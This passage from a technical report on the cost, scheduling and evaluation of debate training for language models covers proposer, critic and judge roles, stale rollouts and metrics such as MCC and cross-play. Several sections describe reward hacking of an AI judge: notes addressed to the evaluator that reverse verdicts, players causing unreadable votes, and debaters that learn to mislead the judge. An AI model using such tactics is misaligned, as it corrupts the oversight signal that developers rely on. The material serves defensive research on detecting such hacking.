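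Private reasoning can also break the cache. Thinking Machines' *Sequence Extension* explains that the standard format for Qwen3 models deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. The proposer's second prompt then no longer begins with the text of its first turn, so the server must process it again and the trainer must store two records instead of one. Prime Intellect applies the same rule in its training framework, PRIME-RL. Keeping the reasoning avoids the problem but makes the context longer. A compromise is to delete old reasoning once every few turns, so the prefix breaks less often.

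In the Gemini experiment, the rebuttal and solution prompts open with different instructions, so they have no common prefix. A developer could instead put the question and public transcript first and the role's instructions last. If the players share weights, they could then use the same cache for the question and transcript.

### Generations per useful response

Users of the finished model see only the proposer's opening answer, so one way to measure how much generation debate training requires is to count the responses the system generates for each opening answer that trains the proposer. In the single-player baseline, that number is one.

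Under prefix-then-diverge, which trains one randomly chosen turn per debate, the ratio is higher. Kenton and colleagues do not report how many responses they sampled at the chosen turn, so take eight as an illustration. If the software chooses the opening turn of a two-turn debate, it generates eight solutions and one critique of each, or 16 responses. If it chooses the critic's turn, it generates one solution and eight critiques, or nine responses. The average is

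(16 + 9) / 2 = 12.5

The proposer trains on eight solutions for half the prompts and none for the other half, an average of four per prompt. The system therefore generates about three responses (12.5 / 4) for each useful one.

With N samples and T turns, the ratio is

T(T + 1) / 2 + T(T − 1) / 2N

With eight samples, a rebuttal raises the ratio from 3.1 to 6.4, and a fourth turn raises it to 10.8. Token use grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, because each extra turn both lengthens every debate and reduces the opening answer's share of the batch.

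This count treats all responses as equally long. A 100-word critique is much shorter than a solution, but the critic's private reasoning has no limit and may be longer than the solution. The count also leaves out the judge and any benefit the proposer gets from practice as a critic. If finding errors teaches the model to avoid them, training needs fewer tokens than the count suggests. Training on every turn of a two-turn debate would need only two generations per opening answer. The third allows critiques of the same solution to be compared, which gives the critic a much cleaner learning signal.

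The extra turns may not help enough to justify the tokens they use. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues got almost all the benefit from the critic's opening position, and they recommend a single critique for labelling answers because it uses fewer tokens. But their critic was free to agree, so even a bare "agree" or "disagree" gave the judge some information. A critic trained to win soon disagrees with nearly everything, so its position carries no information without an argument.

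### When the material is longer than the debate

A competition mathematics question takes up a few lines, but the stories in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* run to over 10,000 tokens. That exceeds the original Llama 3 model's 8,000-token context window, so Arnesen and colleagues had to start from a version that GradientAI had extended to 262,000 tokens. Without caching, the debaters would have to process more than 40,000 tokens of story over four speeches, far more than they write.

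Agents produce much longer transcripts. In their post on the Gemini experiment, Kenton and colleagues say that a single attempt at a task can reach millions of tokens. Thinking Machines offers training contexts of up to 256,000 tokens. Using the longest raises the price of training by about 80% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and doubles it for Inkling, the company's own model, but the prices for reading and generating stay the same. Even if a million tokens fit, reading them once would cost $0.45 at the Qwen model's price. With a separate critic for each of 512 attempts, reading alone would cost about $230 per step.

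A model that accepts a long text may still read it badly. *AgentLongBench* (2026) tests whether models can find exact details in long records of an agent's actions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the class of model that Kenton and colleagues used for both roles, got much worse beyond 256,000 tokens and scored below 40 at a million. GPT-4.1 fell below 30, while Grok 4.1 stayed above 50 even at two million. A critic needs this skill to object to the right step among thousands.

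Judges have trouble at much shorter lengths. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to choose the better of two responses to questions about a supplied text. Most did well on texts under 1,000 tokens, but at 4,000 tokens all four models in the first test fell below 50%, the score expected from guessing. In a wider test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, from the same family as the weaker judge in the Wells experiment, averaged 27.0, compared with 37.5 for random choice. Many models also failed to give their verdict in the required format, so scores this low do not necessarily mean that a model prefers bad answers. Extra training raised the Llama model's average to 40.5, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40.9, but both are only slightly better than guessing.

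Newer judges can read longer transcripts, but cheap ones still trail expensive ones on long inputs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. Using them would remove the cost of eight long evaluations per rollout. The best of them matched GPT-5.6 without reasoning on short comparisons but trailed it by 10–12 points on long inputs. Some were also easy to manipulate. When the wrong response included a note addressed to the evaluator, nine models reversed 17–49% of their correct verdicts, while the other five reversed less than 5%. A proposer that learns to impersonate the judge would quickly exploit the weaker nine. The tests did not include an opponent trained against the judge.

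Giving a small judge a checklist also saves money. According to *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026), judging long attempts with the strongest models often costs more than the rest of training. The paper's method generates scoring criteria for each task before any attempt is judged, and a small model then scores the attempt on each one. Small judges with these criteria gave a more stable learning signal than large judges with generic instructions. A small judge lowers the price of each token, but it still has to read the whole attempt.

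### Shortening what the judge reads

In earlier reading-comprehension experiments, debate helped most when the judge could not see the passage, and helped less when the judge could. Elasky and colleagues conclude that part of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than from better checking. A million-token log is effectively hidden from a judge that can reliably read only a few thousand tokens. Debate could therefore be more useful on long tasks than on competition problems, if the critic finds the evidence and the judge can trust the extract it is shown.

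Summaries are the simplest kind of extract and the easiest to get wrong, because no judge can detect a fault that the summary leaves out. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. A judge with 14 billion parameters saw only the customer's request and the final reply. Four types of fault did not change the reply. The judge flagged 34–76% of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the correct runs just as often because the text it saw was the same. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught every fault of those types and flagged none of the 100 correct runs.

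Who writes the summary matters for the same reason. A proposer has an incentive to omit its mistakes, and a critic has an incentive to omit the context that excuses them. *PRInTS* (Lee, 2026) gives the job to the evaluator, a reward model that scores each step of a search and updates its own summary of the history. This worked for choosing among several finished attempts, but in debate training the proposer would also have thousands of updates in which to learn what the summariser overlooks.

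Several agents can also divide the reading between them. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that splits a document among copies of itself, each limited to 8,000 tokens. On one benchmark, it did worse than GPT-5.4 on shorter documents but matched it on those of more than 40,000 tokens. But on a task that required finding the most common words in a text, it lost information when combining the partial results, and this hurt its performance more as documents got longer. A critic built this way could read a long log, but it might lose a single decisive line when combining the copies' results.

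Quotations lose less information because the judge sees the original words. Arnesen and colleagues' judge read only the debaters' speeches, with a mark on each quotation that matched the story. In a debate about an agent's work, the critic could cite three places in the log, and a program could retrieve 500 tokens around each one, so the judge would read 1,500 tokens of evidence instead of a million. A text match catches invented quotations but not misleading ones, so the proposer needs a chance to cite a passage that corrects them. A quotation also can't prove that something is missing from the log. If the critic alleges that the agent never ran its tests, the proposer has to cite the line where it did.

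Recursion shortens the judge's reading further. The proposer divides its claim into subclaims, the critic disputes one, and they repeat this until the judge needs to understand only a narrow claim about one part of the work, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe. If each round divides the disputed part of a million-token log into ten, 1,000 tokens remain after three rounds. With ten subclaims per round at 30 tokens each, the judge reads 900 tokens of subclaims and 1,000 tokens of log.

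The players have to generate more text to reduce the judge's work. Three rounds of dividing and disputing add six turns to the opening answer. With seven turns and eight samples, prefix-then-diverge would need about 31 generations for each useful opening answer, though most would be short. Some errors also have no single location. For example, a decision late in the log may contradict an assumption made near the start, and the critic would need to quote both because neither looks wrong alone.

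Recursion also brings back the risk that a dishonest player will split an easy question into parts that nobody can settle. Prover-estimator debate is meant to prevent this, but its guarantee is stronger for safety than for usefulness. When small changes in the probabilities would change the conclusion, an honest prover may fail to win with a true argument, though an honest estimator can still defeat a false one.

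## Throughput when turns and the judge must wait for each other

Token counts measure the work in a training run, but how long the run takes also depends on how often the processors have to wait. Debate adds waiting because the critic cannot start until the proposer finishes its solution, and the judge cannot vote until the last speech ends.

### Why one slow rollout holds up a batch

Memory speed is the main limit on generating text, while calculation speed is the main limit on updating weights. Small runs often use the same processors for both tasks in turn, and large ones usually give each task its own processors. For its open model Beam, the company Reflection configured up to 1,920 processors for training and 8,576 for generation, a ratio of about 1 to 4.5, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The system handled more than 80 million rollouts over twelve production jobs.

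A synchronous run follows the basic cycle of generating a whole batch and then updating the weights. All the data come from the current policy, but the slowest rollout decides when the update can start. Sheng, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Laminar*, report that the 99th-percentile response is ten times as long as the median in some tasks. A batch of 512 rollouts will almost certainly contain at least one response from that longest 1%:

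1 − 0.99^512 ≈ 0.994

Extra processors do little to shorten the wait, since the model still has to write the longest response one token at a time. The hardware also runs inefficiently when only a few long responses remain, because a processor takes nearly as long to add one token to each of eight responses as to each of 64. In tests with a small model on eight processors, Tian and colleagues found that processors could be idle for up to 60% of a training iteration.

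Asynchronous systems keep generating while the trainer works, so the trainer receives stale data, meaning rollouts from an older version of the policy. A lag of one version does little to reduce the wait for long responses, but a lag of many versions can slow learning or make it unstable. Tian and colleagues call this tradeoff the staleness dilemma.

Laminar reduces the wait by letting each group of generating processors fetch the latest weights from intermediate servers when it finishes its current work, instead of updating all groups at once. If a few long responses remain scattered across many processors, the system moves them onto fewer processors and frees the rest. In tests on up to 1,024 processors, Laminar's throughput was as much as 5.48 times that of earlier systems.

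ReFlow, Tian and colleagues' system, instead lets the trainer reuse recent rollouts while it waits for new ones. Its largest speedup was 2.06 times. When Tian and colleagues reused a fixed share of the previous step's rollouts, the model learned more slowly and ended up worse, so ReFlow controls the age and mix of the rollouts it reuses. The two systems' largest speedups come from different tests, so they do not show which system is faster.

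### A timing example

Consider four debates that start together, with enough hardware to run all of them at once. The times are in minutes.

| Debate | Solution | Critique | Verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The simplest program puts a barrier after every turn. It collects all the solutions, then all the critiques, then all the verdicts, and each stage lasts as long as its slowest member:

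8 + 6 + 3 = 17 minutes

If each debate advances as soon as its previous turn ends, the batch takes as long as its slowest debate, which is 10 minutes. A fully asynchronous system would also start a new debate whenever one finished. With the same mix of debates, it would complete about 31 per hour, compared with 24 when debates advance independently within a batch and 14 with barriers.

Barriers are especially wasteful when the players have separate weights and their own processors. In the example, the proposer's processors would have work for at most 8 of the 17 minutes, the critic's for 6 and the judge's for 3. With shared weights, one pool of processors can generate solutions for some debates and critiques for others at the same time.

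Removing the barriers saves time only if different debates are slowest at different turns. Hard questions probably lengthen both the solution and the critique, so real savings may be smaller than in this example. Starting more debates helps only while the servers have spare capacity. In tuning tests for Beam, concurrency beyond that point added delay without producing more text.

Even with independent scheduling, a trainer that compares responses within a group must wait for every reward in the group before it can calculate an advantage. When prefix-then-diverge trains the opening turn, eight solutions may each need a critique and a verdict before the trainer can use any of them. When it trains the critic, all eight critiques must wait for the same solution. Other groups can continue, but responses that finish early in a slow group grow stale.

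### Staleness when the opponent changes too

In an ordinary asynchronous run on mathematics problems, a stale response still has the right reward, and only the policy's probability of writing it has changed. The trainer can correct for this change by multiplying the update by the ratio of the new probability to the old one. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a version of this correction for long tasks. The system records each token's probability during generation, and the trainer ignores any token whose ratio falls outside a set range.

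In debate, the reward itself can go out of date, as with the older pairs of speeches that Arnesen and colleagues reused. A solution with a subtle gap may have won 0.8 of the votes against the critic from four updates ago, but would win only 0.3 against the current critic, which would find the gap. The critic's data go out of date differently, because the critic trains on errors that the proposer may no longer make.

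In principle, the trainer could correct for the opponent as well. If *x* is the solution, *y* the critique, and C_old and C_new the two versions of the critic, it would weight the proposer's reward by

C_new(y | x) / C_old(y | x)

This ratio is a product over every token in the critique. If each of 300 tokens has become 1% more probable, the ratio is about 20, and if each has become 1% less probable, it is about 0.05. A few debates would then dominate the update. Two more practical options are to limit the age of the data, or to keep an old solution and generate a new critique and verdict for it. The second option applies ReFlow's idea of reuse to debate without reusing the opponent's old moves.

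Delay can also make the two players less stable. In the earlier example of a proposer that leaves half its solution weak and a critic that checks one half, a step size η of 0.025 made the distance from equilibrium grow by 17% per circle. Now let each player learn from what its opponent was doing four updates before:

u(t + 1) = u(t) − 2η × v(t − 4)

v(t + 1) = v(t) + 2η × u(t − 4)

With the same step size, the distance now nearly quadruples with each circle. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling between their players, so language models may be less sensitive to delay than this small game. But a learning rate that works in a synchronous debate run may be too high for an asynchronous one.

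Systems differ in whether they change the weights in the middle of a rollout. Laminar generates each response with one version of the weights, and Sheng and colleagues found that mixing versions within a response slowed learning. Beam's generators switch to new weights as they arrive, so a long rollout can contain text from several versions, and the system records which version produced each token. Beam still kept improving as Reflection added more training, so mixing versions does not necessarily prevent a large run from working.

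In most of Beam's production jobs, the largest source of staleness was version differences between rollouts in the same group. A fixed program that checks answers scores all those rollouts by the same standard, but in a debate, one solution might face an older critic and another a newer, stronger one. Training would then treat the resulting difference in votes as a difference in quality. A developer can avoid this by using one version of the critic for the whole group, but some servers then have to keep the old weights until the group's slowest solution has received its critique.

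### Serving the judge

A frozen judge needs no training hardware, but it needs its own servers because its weights differ from the policy's and never change. Those servers may receive most of the requests. With eight sampled responses per prompt, as in the earlier illustration, prefix-then-diverge generates an average of 12.5 player responses per prompt and completes eight debates. With eight votes per debate, as in the Gemini experiment, the judge receives 64 requests per prompt, or 84% of the total.

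The eight votes on a debate can run in parallel, so the delay is only as long as the slowest vote. The judge's servers can also process the question and solution while the critic is still writing, leaving only the critique to process before voting begins.

The amount of hardware the judge needs can change during training. In the single-player baseline, the judge's evaluations got so much shorter that servers sized for the first ones would have ended up with about six times the generating capacity needed. If the judge has too few servers, finished debates wait in a queue and go stale. Beam's system admits fewer new rollouts when the trainer falls behind, and a debate system could do the same when the judge falls behind.

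The software then has to turn each written verdict into a vote. Kenton and colleagues use rewards to keep the players' output readable. A player that formats its private reasoning wrongly receives a total reward of −1, and a proposer that gives no final answer in the required format also gets a negative reward. The judge is frozen, so they cannot train it this way.

Suppose five votes favour the proposer, two favour the critic and the software cannot read the eighth. The proposer's reward is 0.71 if the software drops that vote, 0.625 if it gives the vote to the critic, and 0.75 if it gives it to the proposer. If unreadable votes always help one side, that side has an incentive to cause them, for example by writing text that pushes the judge past its length limit. Asking the judge to vote again is fairer, but it could still favour one side if the judge fails more often on a particular kind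 of argument.

The trainer also needs a rule for failed calls. Some of Beam's training used a separate, fixed judge model that could reject solutions that had already passed automated checks. When Reflection required this review, the whole rollout failed if the request to the judge still failed after several attempts, so an unreviewed solution could not earn a positive reward. That default is safe when only one player is learning. In a debate, a reward of 0 for the proposer means a reward of 1 for the critic, so the trainer should discard the debate for both. The developer would also need to check whether calls fail more often when one player is losing, because discarding those debates would leave out some of its losses.

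### Why people can check only a sample

Wells and colleagues used a language model as the judge because reinforcement learning needs many verdicts quickly. Each training step had 512 debates, so a run of 100 steps would need 51,200 verdicts even with one vote per debate. If a person took five minutes to judge each debate, a step would require about 43 hours of work and the run nearly 4,300. A hundred people working in parallel would still need 26 minutes per step, during which the processors would wait or produce increasingly stale debates.

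Experiments with human judges are correspondingly small. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 decisions from humans and more than 75,000 from language models. The human decisions from the whole study would provide roughly one vote for each debate in a single Wells step.

Their results still give developers a reason to involve people. The participants were not experts and judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas hearing from a single adviser did not help. When language models judged the same kind of debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant. An accuracy of 57.6% is too low to treat one non-expert's verdict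 as the truth, so human checks would need experts, more time or several people per debate.

Such checks could run alongside training without holding it up. If reviewers judged a random 1% of the debates in a Wells-sized run, they would see about five per step and 512 in total, which is about 43 hours of work at five minutes each. Ten steps would provide about 50 comparisons with the model judge. If the two normally agreed 80% of the time, the standard error would be

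√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057

A fall in agreement to 60% would therefore be noticeable within about ten steps. The sample should be random, because the players may learn to fool the judge into voting unanimously, and reviewers who saw only split votes would miss those cases.

The human verdicts could also improve the judge. Wells and colleagues suggest fine-tuning it to agree with people on a small set of transcripts. If a developer updates the judge during a run, debates still waiting for the trainer will have rewards from the old judge, so the developer should discard them or have the new judge score them again.

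### What FlexMARL adds

In *FlexMARL*, Jiang, Sang and colleagues (2026) studied assistants for merchants at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, in which several models with separate weights divide a task. They argue that frameworks designed for one policy, such as OpenRLHF and verl, handle three features of this work badly.

A few central agents received over 76% of the requests, so queues formed there while processors assigned to other agents were mostly idle. Each batch had to wait for its longest chain of calls, and the slowest query took nearly 170 seconds. Processors stayed assigned to the same agents even when those agents had too little new data to train on, so average hardware use during weight updates was only 18.8%.

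FlexMARL represents a rollout as a graph in which each node is a call to a model and each edge connects a call to an earlier one whose output it needs. The scheduler sends each call as soon as its inputs are ready, and shifts the processors used for generation towards agents with long queues. FlexMARL assigns training processors only to agents with enough data.

The trainer can also start calculating gradients from finished calls while others are still running. It applies the gradients together when the batch is complete, so every call in the batch uses the same version of each agent. This suits debate because generation overlaps with training and no debater faces a stale opponent. The update still has to wait for the slowest debate, and a trainer that compares responses within a group has to wait for that group's rewards before calculating its gradients.

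Jiang and colleagues report that their system, FlexMARL, was up to 7.3 times as fast as a simple multi-agent extension of a single-policy framework. This comparison favors FlexMARL because the simple version handled all queries one after another. FlexMARL was on average 1.4 times as fast as MARTI, an existing multi-agent framework. Overlapping generation with training made the full system 1.6 to 2.0 times as fast as a version without the overlap. Accuracy on two business tasks was nearly the same as with synchronous training (90.1% and 90.6%, compared with 90.3% and 90.4%).

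The gain from overlap is the most relevant to debate. Removing load balancing made the same two tasks take 21–22% longer, and removing the flexible assignment of training processors added only 5–6%. Both players take part in every debate and usually train in every batch, so one would rarely be left without data. If the two roles share weights, they cannot have unequal queues for separate processors, although the frozen judge could easily become overloaded. A two-turn debate is a short, simple chain of steps, so ordinary code that lets each debate advance independently could probably provide much of the scheduling benefit.

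### What existing rollout servers cover

Tools for training a single agent already provide much of what debate training needs. One is slime, the open-source framework that Zhipu used for GLM-5. Developers can write custom rollouts with several turns, tool use and branches without changing the trainer. Other programs can reach the model servers over HTTP. A central program can run more than 1,000 rollouts at once, with each task supplying its own rules and rewards. Slime also detects failed servers and redirects their requests. It can use separate processors for reading prompts and generating responses, so reading one long transcript does not interrupt other responses.

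*ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia system that goes further in separating rollouts from training by running rollouts as a service. The trainer submits a task and receives a finished trajectory with a reward. The developer writes separate code to prepare the task, run the agent and score the result, and each of these stages has its own workers. The trainer can cancel outdated jobs, and time spent in a queue doesn't count towards a job's time limit. In one test on software tasks, removing the cleanup of outdated jobs cut throughput from 0.37 to 0.30 tasks per second.

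A debate fits this structure fairly well. The second stage could generate the solution and critique, and the third could call the judge eight times. But ProRL Agent returns only one reward, and a complete debate produces two. ProRL Agent also uses a single pool of model servers, which it empties when the policy's weights change, so the judge would have to run outside that pool.

Prefix-then-diverge makes the single reward less of a problem because each rollout trains only one turn. The service could return that turn as the response, treat everything before it as the prompt, and attach either *r* or 1 − *r*. The developer would still have to generate the prefix once, give it to all eight jobs, and keep their results together.

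| Part of debate training | slime, as used for GLM-5 | ProRL Agent | FlexMARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns in the right order | Custom rollout code | Custom code in the second stage | Built in |
| Language-model judge | Custom reward code | Custom code in the third stage | Custom reward model |
| A reward for each player | Custom code | To be built for complete debates | Each call stores its own reward |
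| Several critiques of one solution | Custom branching code | To be built | Built in |
| Separate weights for each player | To be built | To be built | Built in |
| Same critic version for a whole group | To be built | To be built | Weights stay fixed within a batch |

None of the three supplies rules for unreadable votes, word limits or a player that causes a failure. These are small pieces of code, but mistakes in them can be hard to notice. For example, a program that swapped the two players' rewards would train each of them to lose, but the average reward across both would still be one half. Kenton and colleagues list added software complexity among the drawbacks of debate.

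## Measuring progress when the opponent is also learning

In an ordinary run, a developer can track progress by the average reward. In self-play, the average can stay flat either because neither player is learning or because both are learning at the same speed. In *SPIRAL*, Liu and colleagues measured a model's win rate against a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier. It was 52.3% at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384, yet self-play raised the average score on mathematics benchmarks from 31.2 to 39.6. Another model, trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, raised its win rate against that opponent from 0% to 62.5% but gained less on the benchmarks.

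Small advantages over recent copies can add up. A win rate of 51.5% corresponds to log-odds of 0.06. If every version had that advantage over the one 16 steps earlier, and the log-odds added, the model at step 384 would have log-odds of 24 × 0.06 = 1.44 against the starting model, or a win rate of about 81%. But distinguishing 51.5% from 50% at two standard errors takes roughly 4,400 games, far more than a developer would normally play at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights).

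Proposers and critics have different tasks, so their win rates need not start at 50%. Changes in those rates are also hard to interpret. The proposer may win more votes because its solutions improved, because it found a trick that works on the judge, or because the critic got worse.

### Matches between checkpoints

Cross-play, which means matching players from different checkpoints, separates the two players' progress. In this invented example, the entries are the proposer's win rates:

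| | Early proposer | Late proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Early critic | 50% | 65% |
| Late critic | 35% | 50% |

Self-play covers only the two matches at 50%, early against early and late against late. The other two matches, which pair an early player with a late one, show that both players improved. If neither had learned anything, all four matches would be at 50%.

Kenton and colleagues built a larger grid from a debate run with a 100-word limit on critiques. Each player faced opponents from the same point in training and from points 5% of the run earlier and later. Against a fixed critic, later proposers won more often until about 40% of the way through training. Against a fixed proposer, later critics did better for about the first 25%. Neither pattern was consistent afterwards, so both players had probably stopped improving by the 40% mark. The proposer's accuracy levelled off at about the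 same time.

The grid showed no clear cycling, and the way the patterns faded is further evidence against it, though noise could still hide small cycles. In the earlier example of a proposer that leaves half its solution weak, each player keeps improving against its opponent's recent versions even while the pair cycles, so matches between neighbouring checkpoints would show progress indefinitely. Matches between distant checkpoints, such as a proposer from 90% of the run and a critic from 30%, would be a stronger test.

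Cross-play counts the judge's verdicts, so it doesn't distinguish getting better at mathematics from getting better at misleading the judge. If both players learn to mislead the judge, later versions beat earlier ones just as they would if their mathematics had improved.

### Elo ratings for debaters

Elo, a rating system from chess, reduces a grid of results to one number per player. The difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match:

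P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues calculated ratings from a round-robin tournament, where every checkpoint plays every other. A lead of 100 rating points means a 64% chance of winning. Some answers are easier to defend, so each pair debated every question twice and swapped sides. A debater won if the judge's average confidence in it was above 50%. Based on these ratings, the model's win rate against an average opponent was 31% before training and 67% after. The ratings put the final model about 260 points above the initial one, which implies that it should win 82% of their debates, close to the 82.5% the paper gives.

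Rating debaters separately for each kind of argument can show which kinds improved. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* gave debaters one rating for arguing the correct answer and another for arguing the incorrect one. For a proposer-critic game, a developer would need to rate the two roles separately, because the same checkpoint may be a strong critic and a mediocre proposer.

Elo ratings have no fixed zero point. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) set one for the board game Hex by giving perfect play a rating of zero, but debate has no perfect player to use as a reference. Ratings from two runs are comparable only if their players meet each other or a common set of opponents.

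Elo also assumes that advantages add up along a single scale. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. From the first two results, Elo predicts that A beats C only 57% of the time. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, every strategy gets the same rating, although each always beats one of the others. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) extends Elo with extra numbers for each player to represent such cycles. A developer can also keep the full grid and look for results that the ratings fail to predict.

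Nearly identical players also distort the ratings, and neighbouring checkpoints are often this similar. If ten of twenty saved critics rely on the same trick, a proposer that has learned to answer that trick will get a high rating even if it loses to the other ten.

### The cost of the extra matches

Saving a checkpoint after every 5% of training gives 20 proposers and 20 critics, or 400 pairings. With 100 questions per pairing, the full grid takes 40,000 debates, the same number as 78 training steps in the Wells experiment, where an entire run had about 100 steps. Pairing each proposer only with critics from the same and adjacent checkpoints reduces this to 58 pairings and 5,800 debates. The developer can also generate each proposer's solutions once and show them to every critic. The full grid then needs only 2,000 solutions, but it still needs 40,000 critiques and, with eight votes on each,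 320,000 requests to the judge. If each debate is scored only as a win or a loss, 100 debates per pairing give each win rate a standard error of up to five percentage points.

Debates between two rival answers require extra judging, because the judge may favour whichever argument it reads first. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model compares all 28 pairs of eight responses to a prompt in both orders, making 56 judgments. If reversing the order changes the winner, the result counts as a tie. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) ranked 20 models with a full round-robin and with SWIM, a tournament that needs fewer comparisons. The two rankings agreed almost equally well with rankings based on human votes.

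### How well the verdicts track the truth

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the known answer. Arnesen and colleagues measured it in debates between copies of the same model, so that a difference in skill would not decide the result. The measure is easy to understand but depends heavily on the share of solutions that are correct. If 80% are correct, a judge that accepts every solution scores 80%.

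Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead. It combines four counts: correct solutions that the judge accepts (TP) or rejects (FN), and incorrect solutions that it rejects (TN) or accepts (FP).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A value of 1 means perfect agreement with the truth, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that every verdict is wrong. Suppose a judge reads 80 correct and 20 incorrect solutions early in training and again late in training:

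| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted (TP) | 64 | 78 |
| Correct, rejected (FN) | 16 | 2 |
| Incorrect, rejected (TN) | 16 | 2 |
| Incorrect, accepted (FP) | 4 | 18 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| MCC | 0.51 | 0.15 |

The late judge accepts almost everything, as a hacked judge would. Accuracy does not change, but MCC falls by more than two-thirds. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect solutions shrinks from 60 to 7.5 percentage points. This gap determines how strongly training favours correct answers. MCC also falls if the judge starts rejecting everything, so a drop can reveal hacking by either player.

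MCC also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect solutions, though less than accuracy does. A judge that always accepts 80% of correct solutions and 20% of incorrect ones has an MCC of 0.60 when half the solutions are correct but 0.31 when 95% are, so a proposer that gets much better can lower the score without any hacking. This effect would have been small in the Gemini experiment. A rise in the proposer's accuracy from 65% to 75% would lower the same judge's MCC only from 0.58 to 0.54. In the single-player baseline, MCC and the proposer's accuracy fell together, which a changing mix cannot explain. Reporting the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect solutions separately would avoid the ambiguity.

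The proposer's accuracy on held-out questions measures the result directly. It doesn't require debates, because the proposer can answer alone and a program can check the answer. But it counts a correct final answer as a success even when the reasoning is wrong, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, and it does not measure honesty.

The measures respond differently to real progress and to better manipulation of the judge:

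| Measure | Needs known answers | Both players get better at the task | Both players get better at misleading the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play win rate | No | Can stay flat | Can stay flat |
| Cross-play | No | Later players win more | Later players win more |
| Elo | No | Rises | Rises |
| Judge accuracy | Yes | Depends on the mix of solutions | Usually falls, but can stay flat |
| MCC | Yes | Usually steady or rising | Falls |
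| Proposer's accuracy | Yes | Rises | Can keep rising for a time, then stalls or falls |

### When the measures disagree

The four-turn run of Wells and colleagues produced such a conflict. After about 50 steps, the judge's agreement with the truth began to fall while the proposer's accuracy kept rising. Agreement would have fallen somewhat even if the judge had not changed, because a judge that rejects most solutions makes more mistakes as more of them become correct. But the judge also rejected a growing share of the correct solutions, so its verdicts did get worse.

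In a similar case from the Gemini experiment, Kenton and colleagues prompted the proposer to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead a weakened judge. The judge's verdicts were less accurate than in ordinary debates with the same weakened judge, but the proposer's peak accuracy was roughly the same.

The accuracy of the proposer's first answer should decide whether a run succeeded, since users will see only that answer. Arcadia Alignment takes the same position and argues that the judge's accuracy does not have to rise, because even a flawed reward can improve a policy if it is informative on average. Judge accuracy matters in its own right only if the developer also plans to hold debates after training.

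MCC is still a useful warning because it can fall before the proposer's accuracy does. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the speed of the decline may matter more than the level. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's in two-turn debates but fell at a similar rate, and the proposer ended up almost as accurate. In the Wells run, a developer following MCC would have had good reason to read the transcripts at step 50 but not to discard the model.

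### Choosing a checkpoint without known answers

MCC and the proposer's accuracy require known answers, which are missing for the tasks where debate would be most useful. Developers often compare checkpoints by their reward on questions kept out of training. This works poorly against judge hacking because the same tricks work on new questions, so a high held-out reward may reflect only hacking. Kenton and colleagues found a much smaller difference between training and held-out rewards with a language-model judge than with RLVR. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from question to question, while mathematical skill is more specific.

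*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) scores checkpoints from training logs, using the model's uncertainty to estimate how hard each question is at that stage of training. In debate, a question's apparent difficulty would also depend on the current critic, so scores from different stages would be hard to compare.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training. The resulting model won more comparisons than one trained with a KL penalty. But GPT-4 both chose the winners and decided what counted as hacking, so the result depends on GPT-4 being hard to fool.

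Cross-play could be used to decide when to stop training without using the correct answers. Training would stop once neither player improves against a fixed opponent. In the Gemini run, this rule would have stopped training at about the point where accuracy levelled off. That is only one run on one task, and the rule would not trigger while the players were still learning to bluff. The choice of checkpoint also mattered less under debate than in the single-player baseline, because accuracy under debate stayed near its peak.

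### Stronger judges and small sets of known answers

A developer without enough known answers might use a stronger judge that took no part in training to evaluate the checkpoints. There is some evidence that this can work for debate. When Arnesen and colleagues had an untrained GPT-4o re-judge their debaters, its win rates had a 0.98 correlation with the training judge's. For models that had learned to persuade without an opponent, the correlation was only 0.51. Debaters therefore seem to learn arguments that work on more than one judge, but two judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

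Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this kind of shared error. A small model trained on school mathematics with its own verdicts as the reward. A hidden check compared its answers with the known ones. The share that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou then showed the answers to judges that had not taken part in training:

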